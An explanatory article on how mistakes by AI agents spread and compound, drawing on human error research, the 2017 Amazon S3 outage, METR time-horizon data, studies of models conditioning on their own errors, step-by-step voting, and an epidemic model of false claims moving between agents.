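# Error propagation in agentic systems: how automated mistakes spread and why they are hard to undo

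## How an agent's mistake differs from a person's

Error propagation occurs when one wrong output or action causes further errors. In an agentic system, agents take the actions. An agent is a program that uses a language model (software that produces text by predicting what comes next) to choose actions and carry them out through other software, with little or no human input between steps. Agents answer customers' emails, change program code and keep accounts, so an error can cause a wrong bank transfer or delete a file as easily as it can produce a bad sentence.

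An agent can handle suppliers' invoices, which is an ordinary office job. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent opens the attachment, copies out the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, looks up the matching purchase order, enters the invoice in the accounting software and schedules a payment. Each request it sends to outside software, such as to read the file or schedule the payment, is a tool call. The whole job is a workflow, a sequence of steps by one agent or several in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. At every step the language model works from its context, the text it receives when it produces its next output. That text includes the instructions, the invoice, the replies from the accounting software and whatever the model has already written. So if the model writes "1,000 euros" when the invoice is for 1,000 dollars, the wrong currency is in the context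 at the payment step.

"Mistake" can refer here to a fault, a wrong output or a harmful effect. The fault is the underlying defect, in this case a set of instructions that never mentions currency. It can have no effect for months, until the first dollar invoice arrives. The wrong output is the entry of 1,000 euros. The harmful effect comes later, if at all, when the bank sends the supplier the wrong sum. The psychologist James Reason used the term "latent errors" for a similar idea. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) explains these as failures by designers or managers that lie dormant until other factors combine with them.

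Many wrong outputs do no harm. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes early cockpit research which found that pilots fairly often misread an instrument or operated the wrong control, and that they often noticed before anything bad happened. But a tiny error can also do a lot of damage. *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) points out that a single wrong data entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of damage, though errors are usually the easiest thing to count.

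An agent's mistake can differ from a clerk's in speed (actions per hour), scale (how many copies of the agent are working at once) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects). Reversibility is the least obvious difference. An agent's mistaken bank transfers can be harder to undo because there may be more of them to recall, and because other people and programs may have taken more actions based on them before anyone checks. Each individual transfer is as easy or hard to recall as if a person had sent it, and actions range from trivially reversible to permanent whoever takes them.

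### How often people err, and what they catch

None of this shows that agents make mistakes more often than people do. Human error rates are higher than most people expect, and they depend heavily on the kind of work.

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who studies spreadsheet errors, compiled error rates from writing, programming and spreadsheet work. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), he puts the rate at 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions such as typing a word, and at 2% to 5% for units that take some thought, such as a sentence, a line of code or a formula.

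Clinical research shows a similar split, and its data entry resembles invoice work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 and pooled the error rates after removing outliers. When one person keyed values into a database, 0.29% of fields were wrong. When staff had to find and interpret the values in patients' medical records, the figure was 6.57%, more than twenty times as high. Reading an unfamiliar invoice involves some of both tasks. These averages are rough guides at best, because error rates varied widely, from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields in individual databases.

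Evidence on spreadsheet errors comes from experiments and audits. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, collects 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone; on average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Even a low error rate per cell can leave many spreadsheets with at least one error. Another tally of laboratory experiments, in *What We Know; What We Think* (2008), found errors in 51% of the spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. Panko reports that auditors who spent days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them.

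Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, traced the commonly cited field error rate of about 5% of formulas to five studies, some quite informal, that covered 43 spreadsheets in total. The laboratory average comes from many more people, but they were solving set exercises. An error rate of 1% to 5% per step that needs thought seems a fair working range, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

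How many of these errors do people catch themselves? Estimates run from nearly all to none. Most of the classic studies are small, and Alexander's thesis summarises several of them:

- Carl Martin Allwood had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. They caught 69% of their errors.
- Antonio Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people search a database over several sessions. They made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097, or 86%.
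- A hospital study by Barker in 1962 had an observer follow nine nurses as they gave out medicines. The observer counted 93 errors, and the nurses noticed none of them.

*Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) reports a lower rate in the laboratory, where subjects found 25 of their 56 errors.

The type of error explains part of this spread. Researchers in Reason's tradition separate slips, where a person intends the right action but does it wrongly, from mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. Typing 1,900 for 1,090 is a slip, while treating all invoices as euro invoices is a mistake, even if the person carries it out perfectly. Allwood's subjects caught 87% of their execution errors, which are close to slips, but only 52% of their errors of method. Alexander found a similar pattern in pilots' incident reports. Slips seldom appeared, apparently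 because pilots fix them early, while most mistakes and forgotten actions came to light only when air traffic control stepped in.

Feedback probably explains much of the rest. In the 1982 experiment, people most often spotted an error because a calculation gave an extreme value. The hospital ward had no such signal. Staff attributed complications to the patient's illness or a reaction to the drug, and the system had no built-in cross-check against the doctor's original order. The investigators extrapolated to about 51,000 errors a year, compared with the 36 reports staff had filed.

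Diary studies can look more encouraging, but they can't measure what share of their errors people catch, because nobody writes down an error that nobody noticed. In a diary study by Abigail Sellen that Alexander describes, 75 people recorded their everyday errors and needed someone else to point out only 15.6% of them. Sellen's abstract, *Detection of Everyday Errors*, presents the nearly 600 errors collected as material for classifying how people notice them.

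A second person who checks the work still misses many errors. Panko reports that people who inspected a spreadsheet for errors found 60% of them on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Panko's 2008 paper gives a detection rate of roughly zero for errors in the design of the whole model, such as a missing requirement.

So people in an office get a few percent of the harder steps wrong, and a good share of those errors go uncorrected. Reason concluded in *The detection of errors*, a chapter of his 1990 book, that if nobody can guarantee the elimination of errors, people have to find better ways to limit their consequences.

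### A simple model of the damage

Limiting the consequences starts with knowing how many wrong actions there will be. A rough count needs only four numbers:

**wrong actions = copies × actions per hour per copy × exposure time in hours × share of actions affected**

Exposure time is the time from the first wrong action until the system stops repeating it. The share affected is the fraction of actions that the fault affects. In the invoice example, that is the fraction of invoices billed in dollars, say 5%.

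In an example with invented figures, a new clerk has not heard that some suppliers bill in dollars. The clerk enters 12 invoices an hour and finds out after eight hours, when the day's totals fail to match. If 200 copies of an agent receive the same incomplete instructions, each of them enters 120 invoices an hour.

| Who enters the invoices | Copies | Invoices per hour, each | Exposure time | Share affected | Wrong entries |
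|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 1 | 12 | 8 hours | 5% | about 5 |
| Agents | 200 | 120 | 8 hours | 5% | 9,600 |
| Agents that someone stops early | 200 | 120 | 5 minutes | 5% | 100 |

The agents in the second row get one invoice in twenty wrong, just as the clerk does. They make 2,000 times as many errors because each works ten times as fast and there are 200 of them. Stopping them after five minutes prevents 99% of the wrong entries but still leaves about twenty times as many as the clerk made. To match the clerk's total, someone would have to stop them within about 14 seconds, which in practice would take a program.

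Since the agents process 2,000 times as many invoices as one clerk, the fair comparison is with 2,000 clerks. If every clerk had the same gap in their knowledge and took eight hours to discover it, they would also make 9,600 wrong entries. But some would have seen a dollar invoice in an earlier job, and one would probably ask a colleague within a few hours. Two thousand people can share one misunderstanding, most easily when it is in their written instructions, but copies of one model are more prone to correlated errors, meaning errors that occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. That difference is much of the reason to treat agents as a special problem. Speed matters less, because an employer can always hire more people.

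The model assumes that all copies start together, work at a constant rate and receive the troublesome invoices evenly through the day. It includes only the first round of wrong actions, not what other programs then do with the bad entries. It also gives every wrong action the same weight, so a payment that is ten euros off counts the same as one that empties the account.

### A typing error at Amazon

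People can also do damage on this scale if the systems they control are large enough. On 28 February 2017, a member of the team that runs S3, Amazon's file storage service for other companies, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, this person was following an established procedure and, at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, entered a command to remove a small number of servers. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed many more.

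Some of those servers supported the index that records where every stored object in the region is, and others supported the system that finds space for new objects. Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, during which S3 could not serve requests. Other Amazon services that depended on S3 then partly failed too. This is a cascade, in which one fault spreads to many parts of a system. King (2017) reported in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* that the workplace tools Slack and Trello also had problems. For two hours Amazon could not update the individual entries on its public status page, because the page's administration software relied on S3. S3 was back to normal at 1:54 p.m., 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command.

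The four-factor model gives an answer of one here, because one person took one action, which was to enter a wrong command. Everything that made the outage large happened after that. The command reached many servers at once, many services depended on those servers, and the restart was slow because AWS had not fully restarted these systems in its larger regions for many years. An agent or a much simpler script with access to the same command could have caused the same outage. Part of what people attribute to agents is therefore a property of the tools, whoever uses them.

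Amazon's repairs fit that reading. AWS changed the tool so that it removes capacity more slowly and refuses to take any system below its minimum, and began to check its other operational tools for similar safeguards. Such a limit works equally well against a person's typing error and an agent's bad tool call. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* similarly advises that human cognition is hard to change, but that people can create situations in which errors are less likely and easier to catch.

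Reason's 1990 chapter quotes a 1963 line that "machines botch up, humans degrade gracefully". He then qualifies it, arguing that central control of complex, tightly coupled technology can make people's normally useful habits dangerous. The S3 outage is a decent example. The remaining difference is that many copies of an agent can issue dangerous commands all day, with nobody reading each one first.

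### Where agents have the advantage

Agents don't get tired or bored. People do, and it can greatly increase their error rate. Panko reproduces a table of error-rate multipliers from a 1983 handbook on human reliability. On work that requires diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies an experienced worker's normal error rate by five and a novice's by ten. Very low stress doubles the normal rate for both. An agent processes its thousandth invoice of the day with the same model as its first, provided that each invoice starts with a fresh context. But it also repeats a fault in its instructions just as steadily, whereas a clerk who has typed the same odd-looking supplier three times may stop and question it.

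Agents have a clearer advantage in record-keeping. A company can have its software log every tool call, with the time, the input and the reply. Once somebody knows that dollar invoices were the problem, a search of the log can list all 9,600 wrong entries in minutes. In the hospital, by contrast, the paperwork captured fewer than one error in a thousand. A log does not mark which entries are wrong, though, so it speeds up the search after someone discovers a problem but is much less help in discovering it. The company also has to set up the log, with enough detail, before the trouble starts.

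Agents are also easier to correct than people. One change to the shared instructions reaches all 200 copies, and one command can stop them, while a manager with 2,000 clerks has to tell each of them and hope that they remember. Experience reduces people's errors less than managers tend to assume. Panko reports that novices make at most about twice as many errors as experienced workers, and that the rate barely improves after roughly six months.

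Checking by repetition looks like the agents' greatest advantage, but it can miss mistakes that copies of one model share. In the clinical data, the pooled error rate was 0.29% with one typist and 0.14% when two people entered the same values and a third settled any disagreement. These figures come from different sets of studies, so the halving is approximate. A second entry costs another salary when a person does it, but takes only some computing time when an agent does. Double entry catches an error only when the two entries disagree. Two typists seldom hit the same wrong key in the same field, but two copies of one model, working from instructions that never mention currency, may well make the same mistake and both enter 1,000 euros.

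## How errors build up over a long task

When an agent enters invoices one at a time and starts afresh with each, misreading one amount doesn't affect the next invoice. Errors do carry over in longer jobs, such as closing a company's books for the month. The agent matches several hundred payments to invoices, carries a running balance from one payment to the next, and reports the total, so one wrong match near the start makes every later balance wrong.

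The simplest model of such a task assumes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, that the outcome of one step has no influence on any other, and that a single error ruins the result. The chance of getting through n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times:

**chance of success = pⁿ**

An agent with p = 0.99 gets through 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To find the length it completes half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and solve for n:

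**n = ln 0.5 / ln p**

An agent that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At p = 0.999, the length rises to about 693 steps. At p = 0.95, which is near the bottom of the range for people doing work that takes thought, it falls to 13 or 14. A stricter target shortens the task a lot. An agent that errs once in a thousand steps can manage only 10 steps if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

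*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises an encouraging consequence of the same formula. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The length of task that a model completes can therefore keep growing exponentially even when gains in per-step accuracy seem to be levelling off.

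### Catching errors along the way

Agents do sometimes notice that something has gone wrong. If a share d of errors gets caught and fixed, an agent with error rate e per step leaves uncaught errors at this rate:

**uncaught error rate = e × (1 − d)**

With a 1% error rate and 90% of errors fixed, 0.1% remain, and the agent again completes about 693 steps half the time. Fixing 90% of errors therefore has the same effect as making a tenth as many. If the agent caught 86% of its errors, as the people searching a database in Rizzo's study did, it would complete about 495 steps half the time. If it caught 69%, as Allwood's statistics students did, it would complete about 223.

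The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the repair comes before any later step uses the wrong result, and that checking never does harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model prompted to reconsider can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If checking spoils one correct step in a thousand, the agent with 90% detection drops from 693 steps to about 348.

A well-known argument against language models doesn't account for models correcting their own errors. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made it in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on what it has already written.) Sinha and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions like LeCun's: each step has the same accuracy, p, independent of the other steps, and the model never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, the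 chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows for any p below 1.

Agents can recover from errors, which is the usual reply to this argument. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again. This is a good reply for a task of any fixed length, but it doesn't quite refute the argument, because if d stays at 90%, success still eventually falls towards zero, just ten times more slowly. Settling the dispute requires measuring how often agents err, how many of those errors they fix, and whether either rate gets worse as the task goes on.

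### A half-life for agents

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less. Only the final result counts, so an error that the agent corrects along the way doesn't lower its success rate.

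Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that for every minute of work a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already come. This simple rule fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. It is pⁿ again, with minutes of human time in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so the 50% horizon becomes the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

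Ord inferred from this regular decline in success that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks that the agent must all get right, and that agents are probably not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict less than 1%. (Ord's essay gives this prediction as 6.25%, but that halves the success rate each time the task doubles in length, when the rate should be squared.) People may be better at repairing failed subtasks, but Ord also pointed out that the difference may arise because the human curve mixes people of different ability.

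If the hazard is constant, the task length an agent completes half the time (its 50% horizon) should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the length it completes 80% of the time (its 80% horizon). This ratio should be the same for every agent, so anyone can test the assumption by measuring both horizons.

The figures Ord had for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, fit reasonably well. METR's revised figures for the same model, reported in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, fit better. Later models fit badly. The forum thread *tdko's shortform* gives METR's two figures for GPT-5, and METR published its estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, on its original set of tasks, in late 2025.

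| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | any | any | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Ord gives it | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revised in 2026 | about 55 min | about 20 min | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

The Opus figure is uncertain because METR's task set had too few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even the bottom of that interval is 4 times the 80% horizon, though the 80% horizon is also uncertain. METR has since moved to a larger task set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, accessed in October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for the same model, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

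Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its extra parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if the hazard falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. The fitted k was below 1 for every model. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k clusters around 0.6 for agents and is about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 6.6 between the two horizons, while Opus 4.5's ratio would require a k of about 0.48. But the fit put Opus near the other agents, which puzzled Ord.

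The choice of curve greatly affects estimates of how long a task an agent can complete reliably. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 99% horizon (the length of task it can complete 99% of the time) is about 4 minutes under a constant hazard and about 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Nobody can tell from the current data which estimate is right, because METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon directly.

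### What uneven difficulty does to the curve

A falling hazard may reflect differences between tasks rather than an agent becoming more reliable as it works. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent, an explanation Ord had already raised in a footnote in 2025.

If half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, the average hazard falls with task length even though the hazard on each task is constant. Averaged over all tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, a ratio of 6.8. The average hazard falls because the agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks, so almost all its remaining successes are on easy ones, not because it improves during a task. A wider spread of difficulty raises the ratio further.

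METR's tasks are uneven in this way. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR says that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If luck at each step decided the outcome, far more tasks would show mixed results. Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty over part of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and finds that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

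Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve can't show that the hazard falls within a task. For any curve of the usual shapes, some mix of easy and hard tasks produces exactly the same curve while the hazard within each task rises.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. This remains true when averaged over easy and hard tasks, so two runs at one length should both succeed as often as one run succeeds at double that length. If pairs of runs do better than that, doubling the length must reduce the success rate by more than a constant hazard would.

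For each of the five strongest models in METR's original data, pairs of runs did do better. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría with a similar result. Requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of 4. This is consistent with errors that compound as a task goes on, but equally consistent with longer tasks being harder per minute. METR's data can't separate these explanations because nobody ran the same task at several lengths. The result is also weaker in METR's newer data, where none of the ten strongest models showed it clearly on tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times. I'd put little weight on horizon curves alone as evidence for either LeCun or his critics.

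METR has had trouble keeping its tasks long enough. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

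Judgment affects d, the share of errors that an agent catches. Failed tests clearly signal that the agent should go back and fix a program, but nothing similar flags a poor choice of research question, so such errors are more likely to stay in the work. Something similar may explain why progress looks slower inside companies. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that between June and October the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

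### When one error makes the next more likely

Horizon data show whether an agent finished a task, but not where it went wrong. Sinha and colleagues examined the individual steps, using a task so simple that a model could fail only through errors in execution.

The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the result. The model therefore needed no other knowledge and did not have to plan its own steps. They tested open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

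All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in over half of its runs, so its accuracy over those turns must have averaged about 95.5% or less. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for over half of the runs to contain a mistake.

Part of the reason is that accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each turn on its own, so a model that added the right number to a wrong total still got credit for that turn. An early mistake carried forward in the running total therefore doesn't explain the decline on its own.

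Models might get worse simply because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with their own mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, chose what fraction of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. This let them vary the number of mistakes in the context while keeping its length the same.

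Both effects were real. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which only length can explain. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. A likely reason is that a language model's basic training trains it to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a series of wrong sums, that is to write another wrong one.

Larger models handled longer tasks better, but their size did not prevent self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but their accuracy dropped when it contained errors.

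Developers train some models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In this mode, the Qwen3 models kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons why this helped. The training rewards these models for getting the task right, which may weaken their tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn more or less fresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the old turns from the context also helped models that don't reason this way, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

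Thinking also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do at most six with 80% accuracy. Among thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the pⁿ formula, the GPT-5 figure corresponds to about one uncaught error in 10,000 steps.

After an agent mismatches one payment, self-conditioning makes it more likely to mismatch the next, so the errors come in clusters and there are more of them to find and repair. Because self-conditioning can begin only after a first mistake, it can't have caused any of those first mistakes within 15 turns, and it doesn't change the chance of success in a task that a single error ruins. It matters most in jobs that can tolerate a few errors but not many.

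It is unclear how much of this applies to current agents. Adding up numbers is far from real office work, though Sinha and colleagues report that they also found self-conditioning in agents on established tests of household tasks, online shopping and questions that need research. None of the models they tested is newer than 2025, and most leading models now think before they answer. Zhao names two other studies that score models step by step, by Hou and colleagues (2025) and by Serval (2026), but neither is a straightforward rerun of the experiment with an altered history. Someone should rerun it on the newest models, with tool calls as well as sums in the context.

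### Voting on every step

If a long context full of mistakes is part of the problem, one remedy is to keep contexts short. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version of this, a system called MAKER that gives each step of a task to a separate agent with a fresh context.

They tried it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out all the moves themselves usually failed beyond five or six disks.

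In MAKER, each agent receives the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replies with one move and the resulting position, and both go to the next agent. Splitting the task this way would still fail on its own, because with an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero.

So the system has several agents answer each step independently, and it keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues work out how reliable this is in the case where the correct answer competes with a single wrong one:

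**chance that the vote is right = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)**

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. In the repair formula, this means the vote catches 99.9999% of errors. The chance of solving the whole puzzle rises from practically nothing to about 99.9%. With k = 2, it would be only about 35%. The required lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

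Voting works this well only because each agent's task is tiny. If each agent produced a hundred moves, two agents would seldom give the same answer, and the system would have to sample many more answers before one got ahead. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent. This probably explains why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting when their models did many additions in a single turn.

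Before counting votes, MAKER also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It asks again without trying to fix them. The long answers were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and badly formatted answers were also suspect.

MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without error using k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model. For no obvious reason, a few steps needed many more votes than the rest, and one took 18 rounds.

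Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that any programmer could solve this puzzle perfectly with a few lines of code. The puzzle suits their method unusually well because it has a known strategy, a short and complete description of the current position, and exactly one right answer at each step. The method needs something close to all of these. The right answer also has to be the most likely one at every step, or extra votes only make a wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

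Voting may suit plenty of clerical work, such as copying an amount from an invoice or matching a payment to a purchase order. Several agents can vote on the proposed payment before one of them sends it. Voting probably doesn't suit much of what METR tests, since METR deliberately picks tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Meyerson and colleagues got promising early results when they had agents vote on how to divide up a task, but only for multiplying large numbers.

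Voting also relies on the agents making different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 steps of the puzzle, two separate runs of gpt-4.1-mini never erred on the same step. Like double entry, though, voting can't catch a mistake that all the agents make.

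## How an error passes from one agent to another

Most teams of agents exchange plans, summaries and reports in ordinary language, and a false claim in any of these enters the context of every agent that reads it. The agents in MAKER passed each other only the last move and the position of the disks, which left little room for a misleading message.

Suppose a company divides its invoice work among three agents. A planner looks through a batch and writes instructions, a worker enters each invoice, and a reviewer approves the entries before payment. The planner reads the first few invoices and writes, "All suppliers in this batch bill in euros." One of them bills in dollars. The worker opens that supplier's invoice, copies the figure 1,000, and enters the currency as euros, following the plan. The reviewer receives the plan and the entry, finds that they match, and approves the payment.

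By the time the planner's sentence reached the reviewer, it had become a currency code in a form, with nothing to show where it came from. The reviewer compared the entry with the plan, which contained the same error, so it couldn't have caught the mistake without opening the invoice.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or would no longer hold up without it. The worker never writes that the supplier bills in euros, but it has adopted that claim because its entry depends on it. A search of the messages for the false sentence would miss the worker's adoption of it.

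### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists model a disease. Agents exchange messages in rounds, and the model needs four quantities:

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't. The table of all these ones and zeros is called A.
- β, the transmission probability, is the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim makes a reader adopt it in the next round.
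- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks a source.

The update rule is:

**sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]**

The first term is the chance that the agent had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it had not, multiplied by the chance that at least one message persuades it. The symbol ∏ means a product over all the other agents, so the expression in square brackets is one minus the chance that no message persuades the agent.

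For example, suppose the reviewer has a 40% chance of having adopted the claim, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. It reads the output of two agents that have adopted the claim. The chance that neither persuades it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the chance that at least one does is 75%. The reviewer's new probability of having adopted the claim is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 81%.

The rule treats the two messages as independent attempts. That seems reasonable for a language model, which may well give more weight to a claim that appears twice in its context, even if the worker only copied it from the planner. A careful human reviewer would count the two messages as one piece of evidence.

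Early on, when few agents have adopted the claim, the rule simplifies. Each round multiplies the spread by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A), so the claim should grow if

**βρ(A) > δ**

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If five agents all read each other, a message can pass to four others at every step, and ρ(A) is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, ρ(A) is 2.

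In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because no route can exceed a certain length. In a chain of five agents, for example, the longest route has four links. The condition then becomes 0 > δ, which is never true, so a claim should never spread widely in a chain. Yet the "layered" system that Xie and colleagues fitted was a one-way chain, according to their appendix, and 92% of its agents ended up carrying the tracer.

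| Layout of five agents | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Is βρ(A) > δ? | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | yes | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | yes | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | no | 92% |

The update rule works for a chain, but the shortcut derived from it, the spectral radius, does not. The spectral radius describes growth that feeds on itself, which requires a loop, such as two agents that read each other. A claim can travel down a whole chain without one. If the first agent is wrong and each later agent reads the one before it once, with β = 0.92, the fifth agent adopts the claim with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%, and average coverage is about 85%. In the model, the claim eventually fades from a chain, but at a recovery rate of 0.005 that takes well over a hundred rounds, and the experiment lasted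 five.

For a chain like planner, worker and reviewer, the useful number is β raised to the number of handoffs. For layouts with loops, the condition is correct but hardly informative, because the fitted recovery rates are so close to zero that almost any loop satisfies it. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

The recovery rates are low partly because the experiment tracked a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the exact string. An agent can forget a codeword but has no reason to reject it, so the recovery rate δ in this experiment is weak evidence of how often agents correct a false claim.

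The researchers started every agent in the model at the average rate observed after the first round. If only the first of the five agents had carried the codeword by then, that rate would be 20%, and the fitted rule would reach only about 71% by the end. The actual fit is much closer to the data, so the codeword must have spread beyond the first agent before the fitted period began. The chain's parameters therefore describe the later part of the spread and don't really test how it starts.

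### Planting a claim in six frameworks

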